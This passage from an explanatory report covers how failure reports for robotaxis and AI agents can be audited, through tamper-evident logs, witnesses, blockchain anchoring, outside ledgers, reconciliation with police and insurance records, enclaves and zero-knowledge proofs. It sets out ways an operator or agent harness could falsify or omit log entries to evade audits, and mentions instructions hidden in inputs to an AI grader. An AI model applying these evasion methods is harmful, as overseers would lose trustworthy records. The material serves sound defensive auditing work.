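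The operator can also keep two versions of the log. It sends the regulator checkpoints from a version without the scrape and the insurer checkpoints from a version with it. The operator only adds entries to each version and never changes old ones, so every proof succeeds. Computer scientists call this equivocation, or a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't prevent it, so users have to trust the log's operator.

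The regulator and the insurer would discover the split if they compared checkpoints. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an entry immediately sends the resulting checkpoint to auditors, who share the checkpoints they receive with one another. Alternatively, the operator publishes each checkpoint where everyone can see it. The design works only if at least one honest auditor examines every checkpoint. If the operator knows that nobody will examine a particular checkpoint, it can tamper with the entries that checkpoint covers.

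Witnesses automate the comparison. A witness is an outside service that signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier checkpoint the witness has seen from the same log. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough of these signatures. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, argues in *Building a transparent keyserver* that a log with no defence against split views is "just a complicated signature algorithm".

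If each checkpoint needs signatures from more than half of the witnesses, an operator can't get two conflicting checkpoints signed unless a witness is dishonest. With five witnesses and three required signatures, two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If only two signatures were required, the operator could show one version to one pair of witnesses and the other version to another pair, and all of them could be honest. A witness for a robotaxi log could be an insurer, a university or even a competitor, because it sees only hashes and the number of entries.

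A timestamp proves only that data existed by a certain time. A timestamp authority signs a hash of the data together with the time it received the hash. If the authority stamped a checkpoint covering E6 at midnight on 30 September, the operator cannot later move the scrape into October and the next quarter, or invent a log for that night. But the operator can have two versions stamped that night and decide later which one to show. It can also cut off the end of the log and withhold the latest stamp, unless the reader knows that a later stamp should exist.

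### What the tests measured

Tamper-evident logging adds little overhead. The tests provide less evidence that it works against a dishonest operator, because most of them assume a weaker adversary or don't try any attacks.

| Design | Adversary assumed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach, for server logs | A log keeper that is dishonest from the start, with at least one honest auditor | One processor core handles 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if another machine does the signing |
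| White and colleagues, for robots | A robot and its maker that collude after an accident, with an honest recorder | About 110 kilobits a second of network traffic for a small robot |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, for AI agents | An intruder who takes over the agent's machine at some point | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |

*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes a recorder intended for both robots and self-driving cars. It chains the messages from each sensor and sends checkpoints to a ledger that several parties keep. Each checkpoint consists of a 32-byte hash and a 4-byte counter, but signing and packaging raise the transmitted size to at least 965 bytes. The small robot used as a reference writes about 1.4 megabytes of data a second, so one checkpoint per sensor stream per second adds roughly 1%. A robotaxi records far more data, but its checkpoints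 would be no larger. The recorder dropped about as few messages as ordinary logging software until the processor reached its limit.

White and colleagues measured speed and traffic but did not attack the log. They argue that forging new entries would require both the robot's key and the recorder's, and that the recorder runs in protected hardware. Even someone with both keys could not change past entries, as long as the ledger itself remained sound. Chiu, Goldsmith and Kalabić (2021), in *Blockchain for Embedded System Accountability*, built a smaller demonstration that records button presses on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They left out the case where someone tampers with the device.

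In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) simulated an agent that made 10,000 tool calls, then attacked its log by editing, deleting or reordering entries at ten positions and by creating forks, which are split views of the log. There were no false alarms. Ordinary logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, so its overhead is negligible beside most tool calls.

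A hash chain alone exposed the edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later hash depends on it. Adding a Merkle tree for each batch of 100 events exposed those as well. Only the full system, which publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, detected the forks, and it detected all ten.

These results are little evidence about tampering by an operator that controls the log. The chain could reveal an edited entry only because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An operator would recompute them and rebuild the trees, and then only the hashes published elsewhere would expose the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if an attacker takes over a machine and cuts its log short, detecting this requires a copy on another machine.

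Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested signed records of human decisions to restart or stop an AI agent that had halted. The software detected all nine types of attack on 200 records. But the design doesn't cover attacks by somebody who has a valid signing key, and an operator that wants to falsify a record may ask the employee who holds the key to sign it. Requiring signatures from two people helps if they are independent. With this requirement, the software accepted no forged records in 2,000 simulated attempts with one stolen key.

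### The case for a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single computer can rewrite it. Operators can "anchor" a log by writing its latest root to a blockchain. The log stays with the operator, and only about 32 bytes become public.

A public blockchain has several advantages over an ordinary checkpoint. Everyone sees the same ledger, which makes a split view much harder to maintain. Anyone who receives an entry and its proof can check it, not just members of a group the operator selected. The anchor survives if the operator goes bankrupt or the regulator loses its files. Two companies that disagree about what an agent did can use the blockchain record without having agreed in advance on whom to trust.

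That last advantage is limited because a blockchain accepts roots from anyone, so an operator could anchor two logs under two identities and later reveal only one. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to announce beforehand which identity counts. If that identity anchors two roots for the same batch, the earlier one is valid and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The blockchain also doesn't store the entries, so if the operator refuses to hand them over, an auditor has nothing to compare with the root.

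The price of anchoring depends mostly on which blockchain the operator uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each anchor requires and applied assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the agent makes one tool call a second, batches of 100 leave the latest entries exposed to alteration for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network.

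A Merkle root can cover any number of cars, so a fleet's cost depends on the number of anchors rather than the miles driven. Anchoring once an hour from July to September would take 2,208 anchors. At the same assumed fees, they would cost about $5 on the cheaper network and $15,000 on Ethereum itself.

Cost no longer rules out a blockchain, but the fleet has simpler options. It already deals with a regulator and an insurer, either of which could store an hourly checkpoint for almost nothing, and a few witnesses could guard against split views. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamp authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor, but they did not compare their system with either. Blockchains make more sense for disputes between companies that share no regulator, such as when one company's agent delegates a task to another's.

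Some companies instead use a permissioned ledger, which only approved members can maintain. It is faster and needs no cryptocurrency, but its value depends on who the members are. White and colleagues warn that trust suffers if there are too few members or if one party dominates. If the operator runs every computer on the ledger, it can rewrite the records as it could in an ordinary database.

### Logging standards in progress

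Two standards for AI logs, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are close to completion. The European draft was written to support the EU AI Act, which requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

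The drafts deal largely with what to log and why. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of the ISO draft, sets out common logging capabilities, requirements and a model for the information in each event, for use with a risk management system. It also addresses security and privacy. The German engineering association VDE lists the topics on which the European draft sets requirements:

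- how to implement logging
- how to use risk management to decide which events to record
- logging for monitoring after a product goes on sale, and events for its users to monitor
- what the instructions for use must say about logs
- special rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd

That list does not include tamper evidence as a separate topic, although the rules on implementation could cover it. Better rules on which events to record would still help auditors, who often find that a log is intact but lacks the detail needed to classify a failure.

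The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft format for AI agents' logs that includes cryptography. As Bindschaedler and colleagues describe it, the draft specifies a hash chain, makes signatures optional, and includes no Merkle trees or anchoring. An operator could therefore follow it fully and still rewrite its log from the first entry. Requiring operators to send checkpoints to an outside party on a fixed schedule would fix most of this problem at very little cost.

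### Permanent logs and personal data

A robotaxi's log may record faces, number plates and passengers' journeys. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people a qualified right to have their data erased. A log designed to expose every deletion seems to rule out erasing it.

Most designs avoid the conflict by keeping personal data out of the chain. The log entry for the scrape holds a hash of the video, and the video itself stays in ordinary storage, so the operator can delete it without breaking the chain. But a hash isn't always anonymous, because a computer can hash every possible number plate and look for a match. The recorder should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and erase that value along with the data.

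Another approach is to encrypt each event and, to erase it, destroy the key instead of the data. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, a master secret generates a key for each batch, and each batch key generates a key for each event in the batch. An operator can give an auditor the keys to selected events without revealing the rest. Erasing an event is harder, because the batch key can regenerate a destroyed event key. The operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key, but the master secret can regenerate that too. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether erasing keys satisfies the GDPR, which depends partly on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

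Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. Each hash in their tree also carries a summary of the labels on the entries below it. Suppose the rule lets the operator delete routine entries after 90 days, but not crashes. The operator removes a branch of the tree, keeps its top hash, and shows that the summary for that branch contains no crash label. But the operator's software assigns the labels. If it labelled the scrape "routine", the operator could delete that entry after 90 days and still produce a valid proof of having followed the rule.

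Deletion schedules can therefore destroy evidence even when everyone follows them. The fleet closes its crash list on 31 October, and an auditor may need months after that to compare it with police reports and insurance claims. If the operator has deleted the cars' July logs by then, the hashes will show only that entries existed, and the auditor will have to call any disputed July crash undecidable. The operator should have to keep the logs until the audit ends, removing only the personal data that the auditor does not need.

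## Finding failures that were never recorded

Integrity means only that nobody has changed a log's entries. A log is complete for a given kind of event and a given period if it contains every such event from that period.

An auditor can test integrity with the log and a checkpoint, but has to look outside the log to test completeness.

### Why a tamper-evident log is not enough

People who trust a report because its log is tamper-evident usually leave some of their premises unstated. For the fleet, the full argument is:

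1. Anyone who changed a log entry after the software wrote it would leave detectable traces.
2. An auditor looked for such traces and found none.
3. The software wrote an entry for every crash.
4. Each entry describes its crash correctly.
5. The operator counted every crash in the log.
6. Therefore, the reported figure of 20 crashes is correct.

An auditor can recount the crashes in a log and use hash chains and outside checkpoints to confirm that nobody changed the entries, but can't tell from the log alone whether the software recorded every crash, or recorded each one correctly. The log looks equally intact whether a weak sensor missed a crash, a software bug dropped it or someone deliberately filtered it out. A company can also report an event but leave out the worst part, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in 2023 when it reported a crash without disclosing that its car had dragged a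 pedestrian.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no better check of the log can fill this gap. In their model, the operator writes and signs its own records, and it may omit events but never invents them. Outside writers, such as the police, accurately record whatever reaches them, and the operator cannot alter their records. A rule for checking claims is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

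If the fleet had 20 crashes in the quarter and logged them all, the entries, hashes, signatures and checkpoints would be the same as if it had also scraped the van and the software had not logged the scrape. A rule that uses only these records must therefore return the same verdict in both cases. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if there were 21 crashes and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were 20.

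An auditor can use outside records to support the claim that no crashes are missing only if another crash would have changed those records. If the van's driver tells nobody about a crash, for example, the records stay the same.

The assumption that operators never invent events is reasonable for crashes but not for miles, because they gain by inventing miles. The proof also covers only certainty, so records that cannot prove a list is complete may still show that it is probably nearly complete, or roughly how much is missing.

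One way to get the necessary record is to route every relevant event through a system the operator does not control. For many AI agents, a firm can do this by sending all of an agent's emails through a mail gateway, or all its refunds through an outside payment system, but nothing similar exists for car crashes.

### A second log for AI agents

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a record from outside the harness adds. They first examined 16 frameworks for building or running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Only three kept an append-only log, and the framework's own software wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company also found no framework with such a record. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not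 this one.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. This was inevitable because the harness computed the hashes from entries that were already false.

Logs also lose events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several calls in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified release, replies were missing from the log for this reason or a similar one. Each log still looked complete and orderly. An operator that counted errors from these logs would miss every rejected reply.

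#### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

Dai and colleagues had five harnesses run 14 short coding tasks. They then copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. The changes were so subtle that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three models and a panel of 20 people then read the logs one at a time.

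| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Untouched logs judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many logs overall. If ten logs in a thousand were altered, it would flag eight or nine of them, along with more than 400 unaltered ones. Claude would flag about five altered logs and 50 unaltered ones.

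Omissions were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether each aider log was faithful. Claude judged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest logs. These samples are small, but they give no sign that either model could tell when a reply was missing.

The models were much better at diagnosis. In 74% to 91% of runs, they correctly identified from the logs the fault that the agent was trying to fix. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that was supported by something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model to explain a run may therefore get a correct diagnosis along with unjustified confidence in the log.

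#### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues also kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It records every request the harness sends to the model, every reply, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the two logs to find omissions, which are items in the ledger that are missing from the first log. It also runs a "reverse check" for additions and rewrites, which appear in the first log but not in the ledger.

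The fairest test used 84 new runs driven by GPT-5.5, with all the comparison rules fixed beforehand. The program found 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 additions. The reverse check raised no false alarms on the 84 untouched logs, so its false-alarm rate on logs like these is probably below 4%. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 untouched logs because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them.

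In an earlier test on runs driven by DeepSeek, the results were worse: the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but the reverse check also flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs under the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger had no copy to compare. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of those exemptions after reading the logs, so the lower figure is much weaker evidence. An operator that applies the method to a new harness will probably get many false alarms until it adjusts the rules.

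The ledger provides no independent copy of the prompts that the harness writes. For the last tool output of a run, it shows only the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure. When Dai and colleagues tested the checks against deliberate evasion, they found a gap and fixed it.

The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by cutting off every other network connection. The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. This is a bigger problem for a published failure rate, because the operator would normally run both the harness and the ledger.

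The company that supplies the model may keep its own copy of every call, which can help find unrecorded failures. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. But an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no such supplier, and a developer that reports on its own model would hold both sets of records. The ledger also omits tasks that the operator runs outside the monitored environment.

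All the tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days. The method also checks only whether a log is faithful, not whether the agent did the right thing. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the method will miss the error because the log and the ledger will match.

### Outside records of crashes

For cars, an auditor has to rely on whatever other people happened to record. Comparing these records with the operator's list of crashes is called reconciliation. To find crashes missing from the list, the auditor has to start from an outside record, such as a police report, and check whether the crash is listed. Starting from the list and looking for outside evidence can find crashes that the operator moved to another date or described too mildly.

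Police reports are the obvious first source, but people don't report most property-damage crashes to the police. Insurance claims include some of these unreported crashes, because vehicle owners want compensation for the damage.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo published a joint study of such claims in 2024. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo faced nine property-damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 or so that human drivers would have faced, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the human figure of about 26. Claims are a useful check on the crash counts in Waymo's own reports because they come from people outside the company and don't depend on whether the car detected the contact.

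Liability claims are only a partial check, because Waymo supplied the mileage data and some of the study's authors. They also cover only crashes for which someone holds Waymo responsible. A driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi will not usually file a claim against Waymo. An operator can also pay for minor damage itself, such as a scraped door, and an insurer may never hear of it.

#### Car components that log each other's messages

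A single car can also contain several writers. A self-driving car's software consists of components that send each other data. For example, a camera component sends images to another that recognises traffic signs. If the car runs a stop sign, the supplier of the sign recogniser might prefer a log in which the image never arrived.

In *ADLP*, Yoon and Shao make components that exchange data keep evidence about each other. For example, a camera component sends an image with a signed hash of it, and the recogniser replies with a signed hash of what it received. Each component logs both signatures. If only one of them falsifies or hides the exchange, the other's log entry would expose it. Yoon and Shao tested the method on a miniature self-driving car and found that the overhead was moderate.

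But if both components leave out the exchange, no trace of it remains. Yoon and Shao note that components from the same supplier might collude in this way. The method could therefore settle a dispute between two suppliers, but it does little to expose omissions by a robotaxi company that writes most of the software itself.

### Who recorded the school-bus violations

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, passing close to children who were getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the local station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo doing this.

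NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no manufacturer reports or complaints to the agency. The Standing General Order did not require a report because the car hit nothing. NHTSA reasoned that Waymo's cars had very likely done the same thing before, because they were driving about two million miles a week.

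Education Week (2026) reports that cameras mounted on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the violations and that the police received reports of them. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. In one case, the Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

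Tanya Topka, who heads the defects office at NHTSA, the federal regulator, cited the 19 incidents the district had counted in an email to Waymo on 24 November and asked whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December.

Waymo had noticed part of the problem itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, says that the company's own monitoring found the first known case, also on 22 September, and that it led to no citation. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events traced them to a recent software release. The software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way. An operator's records can therefore contain failures that no outsider noticed, which is a good reason to compare the operator's records with those of outsiders.

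Waymo linked 12 citations to this software fault, while the district had counted 19 violations. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the district counted every illegal pass, whatever the cause. Someone would have to match the two lists event by event to find out whether Waymo had missed any violations caused by the fault.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but they kept illegally passing stopped school buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Austin had issued its twentieth citation by 1 December. By late January, Austin's school district had documented 23 incidents, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

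An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why an outside camera is useful. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A search of Waymo's logs for buses with active signals would miss this violation if it relied on the assistant's answer. The bus had its own cameras, which did not depend on that answer.

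In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, and for separate counts of complaints, field reports and citations. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is the right measure of exposure for this failure mode, because 23 violations in 100 encounters would be far worse than 23 in 10,000.

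On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced the investigation with a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

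The public still can't tell how often Waymo's cars fail to stop for school buses. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency's summary lists eight citations from Austin but keeps both Waymo's count and the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation, and few school buses run in summer. In a city without cameras on its buses, the absence of citations would be very weak evidence that the cars stop when they should.

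### Estimating how many crashes are missing

Reconciliation finds specific missing crashes. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many more crashes are missing from every list. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the next catch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

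For the fleet, the crashes on the operator's list correspond to the marked fish. Suppose an auditor searches police reports and insurance claims and finds 15 crashes in scope. Twelve are among the 20 on the operator's list, and the other three, which may include the scraped van, are not. Those three already contradict the operator's claim that its list is complete.

The operator listed 12 of the 15 crashes that outsiders knew about, or 80%. If it also listed 80% of all crashes, then its 20 crashes are 80% of the total, and the total is 25. As a formula:

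total ≈ (crashes on the operator's list × crashes known to outsiders) / crashes on both = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

The two lists together contain 23 different crashes, so about two more are on neither. The fleet's rate is then about 2.5 crashes per million miles instead of the reported 2.0. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Allowing for chance in how the lists overlap, the total could be from 23 to 34 crashes, or 2.3 to 3.4 per million miles.

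#### When both lists miss the same crashes

The formula assumes that outsiders are no more likely to know about a crash on the operator's list than about one that is missing from it. This is often false. A violent crash sets off sensors and also brings the police, whereas a light scrape may escape both. The same three numbers could then come from a much larger total:

| | Happened | On the operator's list | Known to outsiders | On both |
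|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Light scrapes | 48 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| All crashes | 60 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The formula still gives 25, but the fleet has had 60 crashes, and its true rate is 6.0 per million miles. The interval from 23 to 34 doesn't include the true total, because it allows only for chance.

An auditor can guard against this by making a separate estimate for each level of severity. For serious crashes, the formula gives the correct total of 12. No light scrape is on both lists, so for scrapes the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. That is correct, because the lists are too small to estimate how many scrapes happened. The auditor can then report a rate for serious crashes and call the number of scrapes unknown.

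The estimate can also be too high. If the operator pays for minor damage directly, the scrapes on its list will rarely reach an insurer, and the overlap will shrink. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If a police report gives the wrong street and the auditor fails to recognise one of the 12 shared crashes, the estimate rises from 25 to 27.

An operator that sees the outside records first can defeat the method by adding the three missing crashes to its list. The list then contains 23 crashes, including all 15 that outsiders know about, so the formula gives a total of 23 and the list looks complete even though other crashes are still missing. The operator should therefore have to close its list and give an outsider a checkpoint of it before seeing the police reports or the claims. This won't help with crashes the operator already knows the police attended, since it can list those and leave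 out the others.

### Spot checks

An auditor with 15 outside records can look up every one. A large fleet may generate thousands of claims, in which case checking a random sample takes less work. For each check, the auditor picks a real crash at random and looks for it on the operator's list.

If the operator has omitted a share q of the crashes, one check finds an omission with probability q, and n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − q)^n. If a fifth of the crashes are missing, as in the estimate of 5 out of 25, the probability that 14 checks all find nothing is 0.8^14, or about 4%. They therefore have about a 96% chance of finding at least one omission.

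Smaller omissions take more checks to detect. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing crash, an auditor needs 59 checks if 5% of the crashes are missing and 299 if 1% are. Fourteen checks that find nothing are good evidence against large-scale omission, but an operator that hides only its few worst crashes could easily pass them.

The auditor has to draw the sample from a source other than the operator's list, because that list doesn't include the missing crashes. If the sample comes from insurance claims, the result applies only to crashes that lead to claims. Sampling the cars' video at random would avoid this limitation, but crashes are too rare for this to be practical. At 2.5 crashes per million miles, an auditor would have to review about 400,000 miles of video to find one crash, and about two million to find one that the operator had left out.

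This works better for AI agents, because they fail more often and each task is quick to check. If the shop's agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, an auditor who compares 700 random refunds with the payment ledger will find about 14 failures, and can then check whether the shop recorded each one. The auditor can also pose as a customer and request refunds for which they already know the correct outcome. In either case, the shop must not know beforehand which refunds the auditor will check, or it could handle those more carefully.

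## Proving a reported figure without revealing the system or its data

To repeat a test, an auditor normally needs both the system and the test cases. Suppose the shop trained the model behind its refund agent and doesn't want competitors to get a copy. The auditor has 500 test requests and doesn't want the shop to see them, because the shop could train the agent on them. The shop has to prove to the auditor that its agent failed 10 of the 500, without revealing the model or seeing the requests.

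The party reporting a figure and the party checking it could give the system and its data to a third party that both trust. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) argue that such a party is often impossible to find, because it needs rare expertise, strong security and the confidence of both sides. They also considered multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without any of them seeing all the data. They roughly estimate that training even a small image classifier this way, with protection against cheating, could cost $450,000 in data transfer alone. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are more practical.

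### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer with encrypted memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what runs inside. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a set of hashes covering the firmware and the loaded software. The hardware then signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

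Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this mechanism. For the shop, it would work as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and issues an attestation that includes the public key.
2. The shop and the auditor each check the hardware maker's signature and compare the measurement with that of the published image, which anyone can rebuild from its source code.
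3. The shop encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the 500 requests and the program that grades the answers.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the enclave's own software.
5. The enclave releases a single result, 10 failures in 500, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the grading program and the requests. The attestation goes into a public log.

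Besides verifying the signature, the reader has to check that the measurement belongs to the approved software and that the hashes match those the shop and the auditor committed to. The signature alone is not enough because a genuine chip will also sign the measurement of a program that always prints "no failures".

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on enclaves in Amazon's cloud, running the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had little memory and could not use GPUs, the chips that normally run such models, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. The compressed model produced 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

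At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's.

The compressed model got 51.4% of multiple-choice questions right in the enclave, while the uncompressed one got 58.9% on the GPU. Other differences in the set-up may explain some of the gap, but a failure rate measured on a compressed model can't be assumed to hold for the original, even though the enclave can attest that the compressed model was made from it.

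GPUs with built-in support for enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100, should have much lower overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to be as low as fivefold, though they have not built such a system. They also note that these enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which limits the size of the model.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using the same design when AI reviews grant applications. The test inputs then come from applicants, so the enclave also has to guard against instructions to the model hidden in their text.

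#### Attacks on the hardware

An attestation is worth little if somebody has broken the hardware behind it. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of published attack:

- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of a calculation, such as its timing
- attacks that disrupt an enclave with malicious interrupts
- memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address

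Attacks by the machine's owner matter more for failure reports than for most uses of enclaves. A company that rents an enclave usually wants to protect its data from a cloud provider that has little to gain by attacking it. An operator that reports its own failures has a reason to cheat, and if it owns the machine, it can work on the hardware for months. If it extracted the signing key, it could attest to any result. The test should therefore run on a machine that the operator doesn't own, such as one in a public cloud. In Amazon's cloud, though, the parties have to trust Amazon as both the machine's owner and the hardware's maker.

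Because the measurement covers the firmware, readers can reject attestations from a version with a known flaw. But they can't tell whether somebody exploited the flaw before it became known, so attestations from that period are doubtful too. The parties could run the same test on hardware from several makers. An operator would then have to break every kind to fake a consistent result, but anyone who broke even one kind could leak the model and the requests.

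### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers that went into it, and it needs no special chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for the test results of many kinds of model. The operator publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to those weights. It then runs the model on each test case, proves that the committed weights produced each answer, and combines the proofs into one statement about the score.

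#### A worked example

Suppose a toy version of the refund agent describes each request by two numbers, a and b, and scores it as w₁a + w₂b. It pays the refund if the score is at least 12. The secret weights are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2. The shop publishes C, a hash of the two weights and a long random value. The auditor then sends four requests with the right decision for each.

| Request | a | b | Right decision | Score (secret) | Agent's decision (secret) | Failure (secret) |
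|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Pay | 14 | Pay | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Refuse | 9 | Refuse | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Refuse | 14 | Pay | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | Refuse | 10 | Refuse | 0 |

The shop claims one failure. It has to prove that it knows secret values that meet all these conditions:

- The hash of the weights and the random value is C.
- Every score equals w₁a + w₂b, with the same weights each time.
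- Every decision d is 1 (pay) if the score is at least 12, and 0 (refuse) otherwise.
- Every failure equals (d − r)², where r is the right decision, again written as 1 or 0.
- The failures add up to 1.

The proof system turns each condition into equations. For example, d(d − 1) = 0 holds only if d is 0 or 1.

To claim no failures, the shop would need weights that refuse request 3 and still get the others right. Weights of 3 and 0 would do that, but the shop can't find a random value that makes their hash equal C. If it had seen the requests before publishing C, it could have committed to 3 and 0, so the commitment has to come first.

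The shop encodes its secret values as polynomials and commits to those as well. The conditions hold only if certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail if a reader compares the polynomials at one point drawn at random from an enormous set. A hash of the shop's commitments determines the point, so the shop can't choose a convenient one, and anybody can check the proof later without contacting the shop. The proof also includes random values so that what it reveals at that point doesn't give away the weights.

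#### What to reveal besides the count

South and colleagues describe several ways to publish the result. If the operator publishes every answer with its proof, outsiders can check things that nobody planned to test, such as whether the errors fall mostly on one group of people. But competitors can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. The operator can instead prove only the total, but this requires more computation and an extra program that somebody must audit. A failure report could prove a count for each type of task, which would let readers reweight the rates without seeing any single answer.

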